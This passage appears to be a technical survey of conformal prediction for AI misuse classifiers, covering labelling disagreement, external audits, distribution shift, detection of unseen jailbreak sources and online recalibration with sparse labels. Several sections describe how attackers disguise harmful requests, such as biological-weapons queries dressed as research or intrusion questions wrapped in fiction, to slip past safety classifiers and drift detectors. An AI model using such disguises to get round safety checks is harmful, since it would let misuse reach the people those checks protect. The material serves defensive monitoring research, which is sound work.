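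Suppose ten specialists label a question about growing a virus, and six choose "benign" while four choose "biological weapons". A majority vote makes the true label "benign". If the classifier returns the prediction set {benign} and the service answers, the set covers the true label, although four specialists consider the answer a serious mistake. The guarantee doesn't count such cases as misses, however many there are.

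Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, studied this problem in online comments. They used a public collection of comments, each labeled by at least ten annotators. On most comments, at least a fifth of the annotators disagreed with the majority. They trained one model to predict both the majority label and the degree of disagreement, and calibrated both predictions at 90%. A human moderator reviews a comment if its prediction set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the predicted disagreement could be above a limit the moderator sets.

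The second trigger is useful because prediction sets are poor at detecting disagreement. The correlation between having both labels in the set and disagreement among annotators was only about 0.28. A classifier can be confident about the majority label even when the majority is slim. Overall coverage of the majority label stayed close to 90%. These results are for toxicity rather than misuse, and the team had undone disguised spellings of swear words before training, so live requests would be harder to classify. But the same two triggers would suit dual-use biology, with one for requests the classifier is uncertain about and another for requests on which experts disagree.

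An operator can also make the labels reflect the specialists' disagreement. They could label a request harmful if at least two of the ten specialists say so. The limit on misses then applies to this cautious definition, and more harmless science requests will go to reviewers. Or they could give each calibration request the label of one specialist chosen at random. Coverage then means the average share of specialists whose label is in the set. For the virus question, the set {benign} includes the label chosen by only 60% of specialists.

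The definition of "unsafe" can change an error rate more than the choice of model does. Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity score above which a prompt counts as unsafe from 0.3 to 0.7. Qwen Guard's answers stayed the same, but the share of unsafe prompts it missed fell from 29% to 8%, and its precision fell from 97% to 34%. The model also has a third label, "controversial", and its miss rate is 16% if that label counts as unsafe and 53% if it counts as safe.

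Definitions of misuse also vary between organisations and over time. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticises existing guard benchmarks for using ad hoc categories, and notes that the same category can have different implications in different fields. In August 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which requests its biology classifier should stop, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 then handed 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Some requests that the old rules stopped are now allowed, so a guarantee calibrated on the old labels would limit errors as the old rules defined them, and the operator would have to relabel the calibration set.

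The company also draws a safety margin around dual-use requests and deliberately blocks requests inside it that are very likely benign. Whether these blocks count as over-refusals depends on whether reviewers label requests by the user's purpose or by the company's policy. To compare two companies' over-refusal rates, an outsider would need to know which kind of label each used.

### The guarantee as a limit that outsiders can check

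Despite these problems, a calibrated limit has an advantage over most current safeguards because someone other than the operator can test it. Suppose the operator states that the service answers at most 5% of fraud requests. An auditor could collect 300 fresh fraud requests, have independent reviewers label them, and count how many the service answers. If the true rate were 5%, the service would answer 22 or more in just under 5% of such audits, so 22 answers would be good evidence against the operator's claim. If the true rate were 10%, the service would answer at least that many in about 95% of audits.

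The audit is fair only if the operator used the high-confidence version of the guarantee, because the version that holds on average lets individual thresholds exceed the limit. The auditor also needs a random sample of all traffic, since the refused requests alone would never include a fraud request that the classifier missed. In the invented service, finding 300 fraud requests would mean reading about 50,000 requests. This is a lot of work, but it is possible without access to the classifier's internals.

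Rules of thumb are less reliable than conformal calibration at keeping errors within a chosen limit. Kotte found that common rules for deciding when a language model should withhold its answer broke the user's chosen error limit in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, with no sign in advance of which settings would fail. Those settings didn't involve misuse requests, but the same problem exists for a guard whose developer chose a threshold of 0.5 because it is the midpoint. Calibration also requires the operator to choose and record an error level for each category. Legislators, users and biologists can then debate whether 5% is the right level for fraud, which they can't do when only a refusal rate is published.

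### How the guarantee can reassure falsely

In the invented service, a 5% limit allows 1,825 answered requests about biological weapons a year, and it doesn't restrict which requests those are. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Suppose that 95 of the day's 100 requests about biological weapons come from people who ask bluntly, and five come from one capable group that hides its purpose well and is the only one able to use the answers. The service could refuse the 95, answer the five, and meet its limit exactly.

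Tightening the limit to 1% helps less than it seems to, because the service could still answer one of the group's five requests each day, and the group could ask again the next day. The limit also holds only while requests resemble the calibration set. Anthropic says the effectiveness of its own safeguards against such weapons may change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how harm accumulates. Fraud causes harm roughly in proportion to the number of successful requests, so a service that answers only 5% of fraud requests prevents most of the harm, even if the most skilled fraudsters get through. A policy-maker can reasonably base a fraud policy on such a limit. With biological weapons, nearly all the expected harm may come from a few capable people, and an average over all requests hardly reflects whether they succeed. For requests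 about these weapons, the operator also needs evidence from skilled attackers who have tried to break the system, including how long it took them.

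## Changes in traffic and unfamiliar attacks

The limits in the previous sections hold only while live requests are exchangeable with the calibration requests. After deployment, harmful requests can become more common, new users can phrase familiar requests differently, and attackers can find disguises that the calibration set doesn't contain. A calibrated threshold remains valid under some of these changes. An operator can correct it for others using unlabelled requests, but the rest require new labels.

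### When only the base rates change

Suppose the share of harmful requests in the invented service rises from 1% to 10%. Each harm category becomes ten times as common, but the requests within a category look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. It could happen if a news report prompted many more people to try a familiar fraud. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that label shift can break marginal coverage but not class-conditional coverage.

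The table shows both effects. The single threshold is the one from the earlier example, where the sets contain "benign" for 96% of benign requests and never contain the correct category for a harmful request. The daily counts are based on the same assumption as before, that the service answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of benign ones.

| | 1% harmful | 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage, single threshold | 95.04% | 86.4% |
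| Marginal coverage, separate thresholds at 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful requests answered a day | 500 | 5,000 |
| Benign requests refused a day | 49,500 | 45,000 |
| Refusals that are justified | 16% | 68% |

Separate thresholds for each category keep their coverage guarantees when only the frequencies of the categories change. A new fraud request still comes from the same source as the old ones, so its score is exchangeable with the fraud scores in the calibration set. The rank argument within a category doesn't use that category's frequency. If every category has at least 95% coverage, any mixture of them does too. Label-weighted coverage also still holds, because the operator chooses its weights and they don't depend on the traffic.

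Decisions based on adjusted probabilities do change, because the adjustment uses the base rates in live traffic. For the birthday verse, the expected loss from answering rises from 0.02 to 0.23, more than half the 0.4 loss from an escalation. An operator who kept the old base rates would underestimate the expected loss from answering about tenfold.

An operator with too few examples for separate thresholds can restore marginal coverage by reweighting. Podkopaev and Ramdas weight each calibration request by its category's new base rate divided by the old one. This weight is 10 for the harm categories and about 0.91 for benign. To test a label for a new request, they add that label's weight at an infinite score. The threshold is the score at which the cumulative weight, counted from the lowest score, reaches 1 − α of the total. It differs slightly between labels because the added weight does.

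The operator can estimate the new base rates from the share of requests the classifier flags, without labelling any new requests. If the classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, it flags 5.9% of traffic when 1% is harmful and 14% when 10% is harmful. An operator who sees the flag rate rise to 14% can therefore infer that 10% of traffic is harmful. The estimate is unreliable for the rarest categories, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the benign flag rate changes it by about 0.11 points, which is 11 times the base rate of requests about biological weapons.

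Podkopaev and Ramdas prove coverage with estimated weights only in the limit, as the data for the estimate grow. They tested the method on wine ratings, changing the shares of three quality classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage was close to the target with the true weights, slightly below it with estimated weights, and much worse without weights. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives a guarantee for finite samples. It builds a confidence region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, and then prediction sets that allow for every value in the region. A set can miss the true class only if the region misses the true weights or the conformal step fails, so coverage is at least 1 − α − δ. Separate thresholds for each category need no estimate of the base rates, which is a good reason to prefer them for any category with enough examples.

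### When the wording changes but the labelling rule does not

Traffic also changes when a service gains users who write differently, for example in another language. If the frequency of texts changes but the correct label for each text stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. It can invalidate the error guarantees of separate thresholds for each category, as well as those of a single threshold, because the mix of requests within each category changes.

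If a calibration set has 900 English and 100 Spanish requests, a threshold that covers 92% of the English requests and 72% of the Spanish ones covers 90% overall. If half of the new traffic is in Spanish, coverage falls to 82%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues correct for this kind of shift with weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019).

1. For each calibration request *x*ᵢ, find the density ratio *w*(*x*ᵢ), which is how common such a request is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. Here it is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for Spanish and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for English.
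2. When a new request *x* arrives, give calibration request *i* the share *w*(*x*ᵢ)/(*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*)).
3. Put the remaining share, which belongs to the new request, at an infinite score.
4. Go up the calibration scores from the smallest, adding the shares, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

The 100 Spanish requests now carry as much weight together as the 900 English ones, which matches the new traffic.

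The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we see all *n* + 1 requests without knowing which is the new one. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that a request is the new one equals its share of the total weight, which is larger for requests more typical of the new traffic than of the calibration traffic. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

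Multiplying every ratio by the same constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the shares. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio within one category is *w*(*x*) times a constant if the labelling rule is unchanged. The operator can therefore keep separate thresholds by running the weighted procedure within each category with the same ratios, which restores class-conditional coverage. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same method for label shift and covariate shift, with weights proportional to the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions.

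Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common approximation of this loss, the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, 1,000 requests have an effective sample size of about 360, so coverage varies between calibration sets roughly as much as it would with 360 equally weighted requests.

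Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make, predicting a range of numbers for each. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test points but only 82.2% after the team changed the mix of test conditions. Coverage was 90.8% with the true density ratios and 91.0% with ratios estimated by a classifier trained to tell old points from new ones. If this classifier gives a point the probability *p* of being new, the estimated ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), up to a constant.

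That test had five measured features, and every new point resembled some old ones. Weighting only changes how much each calibration request counts, so it can't make up for a disguise that no calibration request uses. With the true ratio, the method would handle such a request cautiously. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and α is 0.1, a new request with a ratio above about 111 gets a set with every label, and the operator can escalate it. But an estimated ratio may be much too small to produce that set.

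### When a category's own requests change

Attackers deliberately change the requests within a category, including to forms that reviewers haven't labelled. Suppose many users start to wrap technical questions in fiction, a format absent from the calibration set. Novelists might send all of these requests, or a tenth might come from people who want to break into a network, whose requests should be labelled "intrusion". The old labels and the new texts can be identical in both cases.

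A method without new labels must then return the same sets in both worlds. If it includes "intrusion" often enough to cover the attackers in one world, it adds the label to many sets needlessly in the other. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for every method that uses labelled old requests and unlabelled new ones, including methods that make random choices, even when the supply of unlabelled requests is unlimited. The result doesn't rule out the two repairs above, because label shift and covariate shift both assume a link between the old labels and the new ones.

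Han and colleagues propose labeling some new requests from every category and computing new thresholds from them. To be 95% confident that the thresholds for all four categories hold, the invented service needs at least 99 new examples per category at a 5% error level, and 505 at a 1% level. Their experiments on action recognition and images also show that old separate thresholds can help after some shifts and fail after others. Overall coverage was sometimes good when coverage for particular categories was very low, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the old thresholds are helping or failing.

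### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the loss of coverage for any kind of shift. They use the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the requests are independent, ordinary split conformal prediction loses at most

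2 × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)/(*n* + 1)

of its coverage, where *d*ᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration request *i* and that of the new request.

When the harmful share rises from 1% to 10%, nine percentage points of probability move from benign to harmful requests, so every distance is 0.09 and coverage can fall by at most about 18 points. If all calibration requests come from one distribution, the limit is nine points, because changing only the new request's distribution can't change the probability of any event by more than the distance. The single threshold in the first table lost 8.6 points.

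The same argument applies within a category. If half of the requests about biological weapons start using a disguise that earlier requests never used, the distance is 0.5, and coverage for that category could fall from 95% to 45%. Barber and colleagues call the result meaningless when the limit on the loss is extremely large. An operator also can't calculate the distance for a disguise that nobody has noticed.

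They also prove a sharper version, which compares the distributions of the nonconformity scores instead of the requests. A shift, such as an unusual new style of writing, can therefore reduce coverage only if it changes the scores.

For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest fixed weights that fall with the age of the calibration request, for example 0.99 for the latest request, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while that of the weighted version stayed close to the target. Unlike density ratios, these weights preserve the full guarantee if no shift occurs. With the weights in this example, which add up to at most 99, any error level below 1% puts every label in every set. The weights help only if newly labelled requests keep arriving, and an operator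 who has those could also adjust the threshold continuously.

### Detecting a shift from the scores

Labels for live requests arrive late or not at all, but the classifier's scores are available at once. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether these scores can be used to detect a shift in traffic. The study covered two small models fine-tuned on safety prompts (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two larger models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrases of harmful prompts or public collections of jailbreaks.

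The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the shift without raising a false alarm, either before the shift or on a matching stream with no shift. With windows of 100 scores, detection took 39.7 prompts on average. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms. Paraphrases took about 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the small models and 70 to 86 with the large ones, so an operator should tune the monitor to the classifier in use.

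The shifts were much larger than those a real service would usually see, because the prompts before the change were all benign and those after it were mostly harmful. In the invented service, the tenfold rise affects only 9% of traffic, so the gap between the distributions is at most 0.09. With two windows of 100 scores, a gap must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a gap of 0.09 would take windows of roughly 500 scores, which a service with a million requests a day can easily collect. For biological weapons alone, detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic would take windows of about 4.6 million scores.

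An operator concerned about that category should count the requests that the classifier flags for it. Suppose the classifier flags 50,000 benign requests a day as possible biological weapons requests and also flags 95% of the real ones. Another 900 real requests would add 855 flags, nearly four times the chance variation in the daily count.

Variety in benign traffic causes the opposite problem. Leong used DeBERTa to score a benign mix of ordinary prompts, assistant conversations, code, creative writing and longer dialogues. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. The classifier scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even the rest had an unusual distribution of scores. An increase in creative writing could therefore trigger the alarm without any increase in misuse. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic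 reduced false alarms to 2.6%.

### Density ratios that fail silently

Leong also tested whether weighted conformal prediction could restore 90% coverage after an alarm. Leong estimated density ratios by training a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones using each classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. The resulting weights were limited to between 0.1 and 10. The table gives coverage after the shift without and with weights, calculated from the published differences.

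| Classifier | Coverage before shift | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% / 98.5% | 39.5% / 78.5% | 58.5% / 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% / 81% | 36.5% / 37% | 90% / 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% / 56% | 17.5% / 19% | 63% / 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% / 76.5% | 19% / 19.5% | 47% / 53% |

For every model except DeBERTa, the weights collapsed to a single value. These models' embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so with only a few hundred prompts the logistic regression could separate old from new perfectly. It classified every calibration prompt as certainly old, so each one got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, apart from a small effect of the new prompt's own weight. The effective sample size did not reveal the problem because it was 300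 out of 300, normally the best possible value.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' did. Leong did not measure the effect of the 32-dimension reduction on the other shifts. For Llama Guard, the effective sample size was only about 20, so the average result may not hold for any one deployment.

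Before trusting a ratio estimator's weights, an operator should check that the estimator can distinguish old from new requests on data it has not seen. Leong split unshifted Text-Moderation embeddings at random into pretend "old" and "new" groups. A logistic regression told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did no better than chance on held-out data.

The coverage figures reflect both a change of wording and a complete change of categories, because every calibration prompt was benign and every prompt after the shift was labelled harmful. A threshold set on benign prompts can be badly wrong for harmful ones even if their wording never changes. The weights probably helped by emphasising the benign prompts that looked most like harmful ones, which tend to have worse scores and so loosen the threshold. A separate threshold calibrated on old harmful prompts would be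 a more useful comparison for a misuse classifier, but Leong did not test one. Leong's implementation also gave each new prompt a fixed weight instead of its own density ratio, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply.

The method may have reached 98.5% coverage with DeBERTa by returning both labels for most prompts, but Leong did not measure the size of the prediction sets.

### Recognising an attack source nobody has catalogued

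An operator can't tell from a change in the scores whether users have switched between familiar attacks or found a new one. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use conformal p-values to test whether any known source, meaning an attack method applied to a particular AI model, could have produced the recent attack prompts.

For each known source, they keep a calibration set of attack prompts, represented by the internal activations of the model under attack. The nonconformity score measures how far a prompt lies from the centre of that source, allowing for how widely its prompts spread in each direction. The p-value of a new prompt against a source is

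(1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score)/(*n* + 1).

If the prompt comes from that source, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, so a small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from there.

The detector raises an alarm only if a prompt fits every known source badly. The Bonferroni rule, a common alternative, would raise one if the prompt fit any single source badly. It would often flag prompts from known sources, because a prompt from one source usually fits the others badly. Suppose a prompt has p-values of 0.5 and 0.01 against two sources. Their negative logarithms are 0.69 and 4.6, and the smaller one is low because the prompt fits the first source well. With p-values of 0.02 and 0.01, the smaller negative logarithm is 3.9, because the prompt fits neither source well.

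One prompt can look odd by chance, so the main version, Persist-3, averages these logarithms over the last ten prompts for each source and takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm when the smallest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, so the decision depends on only the last 12 prompts. Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a variant that adds up evidence over the whole stream.

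The tests covered eleven attack methods and four open models, and each test treated one method as unknown. Thresholds were chosen from known sources only, allowing false alarms in at most 1% of 1,000-prompt streams from a single source. Persist-3 detected the unknown source in 45.8% of the streams, and the cumulative variant detected it in 64.8%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 test streams from a single known source. Persist-3 quickly discards evidence of an old source when an attacker switches methods, but evidence that is weak in any 12 prompts can add up over hundreds.

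Across the eleven methods, the detection rate depended almost entirely on how different the new source was from the nearest known one (correlation 0.98). A slight modification of a known attack would therefore often go unnoticed, although a guard trained on the original might still catch it.

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on one model, Llama 2, to see what the detectors added to two existing guardrails. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each combination stopped.

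| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 points required escalating another 8% to 16% of the prompts in those streams. More than half of the successful attacks still got through in every case, even though Qian and colleagues assumed that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

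The streams also contained only attack prompts, mostly from one source at a time. In the invented service, 99% of requests are benign, and these don't resemble any known attack source, so they could trigger the alarm. An operator might add benign traffic as another known source, but a window that mixes several sources can also trigger the alarm, because no single source accounts for all ten prompts. The method seems better suited to checking one account's requests after another classifier has flagged them as suspicious. It would then miss new attacks that the other classifier doesn't flag, unless that classifier had flagged some of the attacker's earlier attempts.

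### Sets widened against small changes

An operator can make the prediction sets large enough in advance to withstand a limited change to the input, instead of waiting for an alarm. Most work on this concerns images, where an attacker alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker is usually allowed any change whose ℓ2 norm is at most a budget ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

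Suppose no change within the budget can raise a label's nonconformity score by more than *M*. The operator calibrates on unaltered inputs and adds *M* to the threshold *q*. The true label of an unaltered input scores at most *q* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, its score after the attack is at most *q* + *M*, so the label is still in the set.

*M* is hard to find for a neural network. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method by Gendler and colleagues that uses randomized smoothing. The method replaces the score with its average over many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. This average can't change quickly as the input changes. For example, if the attacker's budget is half the standard deviation of the noise, the attacker can raise a smoothed score of 0.80 to at most 0.91.

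In the running example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.91 would admit any label with a probability of at least 0.09. The set for the question about a bacterial culture would grow from {benign} to {benign, intrusion, biological weapons}. Protecting against even this limited attacker would therefore send more harmless requests to reviewers.

Kang and colleagues reduce this problem by adding models that recognise related concepts, along with rules that connect them. If an altered speed limit sign makes the main model assign a 90% probability to "stop sign", a second model can still detect that the sign isn't octagonal. A rule that stop signs are octagonal, given a weight of 3, then reduces the probability to about 31%. On road signs and two other image collections, their method guaranteed significantly higher coverage under attack than earlier methods.

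This model fits reworded requests badly. A tiny change to an image's pixels leaves its content the same, so the budget separates disguises from real changes of label. Text has no comparable measure of change, since replacing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one, while a complete rewrite can keep the original purpose. Distance between embeddings doesn't solve this, because a small distance doesn't guarantee the same label and a paraphrase can lie far from the original.

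An attacker who rewrites a request also has no reason to keep the changes within a budget, because nobody compares the new version with the old one. The attacker only needs a text that gets a useful answer. For most harmful requests, some rewording will probably look benign to the classifier. A threshold loose enough to cover every such rewording would put almost every label in every prediction set.

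## Recalibration in deployment with few labels

When attackers change the requests within a category, old labels can't show the operator where the threshold should be. New labels can, and an operator who keeps receiving them can adjust the threshold after every request instead of waiting for a shift detector's alarm. If every request eventually gets a label, a simple rule brings the long-run error rate to its target on any traffic. But a misuse service labels few requests, and hardly any of those it answers, so it needs a different rule with a weaker guarantee. (An error in this section is a prediction set that leaves out the true label, harmful or benign. A miss is an error on a harmful request.)

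### Widening after an error, narrowing after a success

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a working level α<sub>t</sub>, which they update after each request:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ × (α − error<sub>t</sub>).

Here error<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, an error lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next sets. A correct set raises it by 0.0005, which narrows them. Nine correct sets therefore offset the change from one error, so the level stays steady on average at 90% coverage.

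The proof first shows that the working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below zero, the method returns every label, so it can't make an error and the level rises again. If the level goes above one, the method returns the empty set, makes an error, and the level falls. After *T* requests, the total change in the level is γ times the difference between α*T* and the number of errors, so the limits on the level also limit that difference. With the values above, the error rate over *T* requests is within 181/*T* of 10%, or about 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 requests. The proof doesn't assume exchangeability or anything else about where the requests come from.

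Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on share price volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 American presidential election, with a 90% target. With a fixed level, coverage fell far below 90% for shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and for the election data when the results moved from one time zone to the next. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. Neither test involved text or people trying to cause errors.

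A rule that ignores the request and returns either every label or none can also meet the guarantee, so whether the sets are useful depends on the classifier's scores.

A constant step size also keeps the threshold moving when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that tight control of the error rate makes some instability unavoidable. An algorithm can keep its error rate within a multiple of 1/√*T* of the target on every sequence and still do about as well as split conformal prediction on stable traffic. Tighter control, such as the multiple of 1/*T* that adaptive conformal inference achieves with a constant step, makes it do worse on stable traffic. They achieve 1/√*T* control without that loss by running split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the running count of errors is about to leave the permitted range.

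### Why a misuse classifier seldom learns of its errors

Gibbs and Candès point out that their method needs the true label after every prediction. Leong notes that safety systems usually don't get labels in real time, so an operator may learn of a fall in accuracy only days or weeks later.

The available labels are also unrepresentative. If reviewers label only the requests that the service escalates, their sample leaves out most misses, as does a calibration set collected from flagged requests. Adaptive conformal inference applied to these labels alone would register few errors and narrow the prediction sets. The service would then answer more harmful requests while the recorded error rate stayed low.

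*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies one kind of partial feedback, in which the method learns the true label only when the prediction set contains it. A missing label therefore means that the set was wrong. In a service that screens for misuse, a missing label doesn't show whether the classifier made an error, because a fraudster who gets a useful letter from the service doesn't report it.

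Labelling a random sample avoids this bias. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, assume that the label for request *t* arrives with a known probability *p*<sub>t</sub>. They update the threshold only when the label arrives and divide the step by *p*<sub>t</sub>, so that on average the threshold moves as much as it would with full labelling. They tested this on stock prices and electricity data, and on a robot arm that asked for more help after its human teacher changed how the arm should wipe a drawing.

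Dividing the step by the labelling probability makes the threshold move in much larger jumps. With 5% of requests labelled, a step of 0.005 becomes 0.1, so one labelled error moves the threshold by 0.09 instead of 0.0045. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, prove a long-run guarantee for a related method. The guarantee holds on average over which requests get labels, and it weakens as the smallest labelling probability falls.

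An operator who keeps logs can use this approach by having reviewers label a random 5% of all requests, including answered ones, after the service has dealt with them. Skalse and colleagues consider a harder case in which the service either decides a request itself or obtains its label, but never both. Escalation works this way because the reviewer decides every request they label, so the service never learns whether the prediction sets it acted on were correct.

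### Online conformal prediction with queries

Their method, OCPQ, chooses among a fixed list of thresholds between 0 and 1. For a threshold *m*, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is within *m* of the highest one. A threshold of 0 gives only the most probable label and a threshold of 1 gives every label. The operator chooses a number β between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the method favours coverage over small sets. For a stream of *T* requests, the method works as follows.

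1. Give every threshold a score of zero.
2. When a request arrives, send it for labelling with probability ε = 1/*T*<sup>1/3</sup>, and return no set.
3. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × its score), and return its set. The learning rate η is √(ln *M*)/*T*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *M* is the number of thresholds. Nobody checks the set.
4. After labelling a request, work out the reward that each threshold would have earned. The reward is 0 if its set leaves out the true label, and 1 − *m*(1 − β) if its set contains it.
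5. Add 1 − (1 − reward)/ε to the threshold's score. After an unlabelled request, add 1 to every score, which leaves the drawing probabilities unchanged.

The table shows the update for the letter in a bank's name, which has probabilities of 0.55 for benign, 0.30 for fraud, 0.14 for intrusion and 0.01 for biological weapons. In this example, the reviewer labels the letter as fraud, β is 0.75 and *T* is 6,404, so ε is about 5.4%.

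| Threshold | Prediction set | Reward | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {benign} | 0 | −17.6 |
| 0.2 | {benign} | 0 | −17.6 |
| 0.4 | {benign, fraud} | 0.90 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | All four labels | 0.85 | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | All four labels | 0.80 | −2.7 |
| 1 | All four labels | 0.75 | −3.6 |

One label updates all six thresholds, including those that the service would not have used. The update lowers the probability of drawing the threshold 0, relative to that of drawing 0.4, by about 6%.

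A threshold's score rises by 1 with probability 1 − ε and by 1 − (1 − reward)/ε with probability ε, so its expected rise equals the reward. Each score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the total reward the threshold would have earned so far.

### From rewards to a coverage bound

The proof compares the method with the single threshold that would have earned the most over the whole stream. The difference in total reward is called regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

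(ln *M*)/η + ε*T* + (η/ε)*T*.

The first term is the regret from starting without knowing which threshold is best. The second comes from labelled requests, which give no reward, and the third from estimating rewards from few labels. With the settings above, the sum is *T*<sup>2/3</sup> × (2√(ln *M*) + 1). Unless β is 1, the worst-case regret of any method for this problem grows at least as fast as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

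The threshold 1 always includes the true label and earns β on every request, so the best threshold earns at least β*T* in total. The method therefore earns at least β*T* minus its regret. It earns nothing from an error and at most 1 from a correct set, so the number of correct sets is at least as large as its total reward. Dividing by *T* gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln *M*) + 1)/*T*<sup>1/3</sup>.

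This coverage treats labelled requests as errors, although a reviewer has dealt with them.

### The test on safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts with safety labels. They used one safe label and 13 harm labels, covering privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious use. For the classifier, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 10,719 plainly worded prompts. On separate test prompts, it correctly classified 78.5% of the plain ones but only 59.1% of the adversarial ones, which are reworded to hide their purpose.

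The method then handled 8,584 plain and 6,404 adversarial prompts as two separate streams, labelling about 5% of each. On the adversarial stream with β = 0.75, going from 8 thresholds to 64 cut the average prediction set from 5.75 to 2.99 of the 14 labels and lowered coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%. Going beyond 64 made little further difference. Coverage on the unlabelled requests alone was about 82% with 8 thresholds and 76% with 64.

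Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ, using 32 thresholds, with adaptive conformal inference, which used the label of every prompt. Adaptive conformal inference returned smaller sets at similar coverage, but they found the difference in size surprisingly small, given that OCPQ used about a twentieth of the labels.

This test is the closest to misuse detection of any for methods that adjust thresholds during use, but it is easier than deployment in one respect: each stream was in random order, so the traffic didn't change partway through. An operator with stable traffic could label about 345 adversarial prompts once, compute an ordinary split conformal threshold and have a firmer guarantee for the remaining traffic. The case for OCPQ is strongest when traffic keeps changing, but Skalse and colleagues tested a sudden change within a stream only on images. Coverage dropped when the images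 became distorted, then recovered quickly.

### What the bound is worth

The measured coverage was much higher than the bound. With 32 thresholds and 6,404 requests, the possible shortfall is 4.72/18.6, or about 0.25, so β = 0.75 guarantees an expected coverage of only about 50%. The table shows how slowly this guarantee improves. Its last two rows use the invented service's million requests a day.

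| Requests | Share labelled | Requests labelled | Possible shortfall from β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,404 | 5.4% | 345 | 25 points |
| 1 million (one day) | 1% | 10,000 | 4.7 points |
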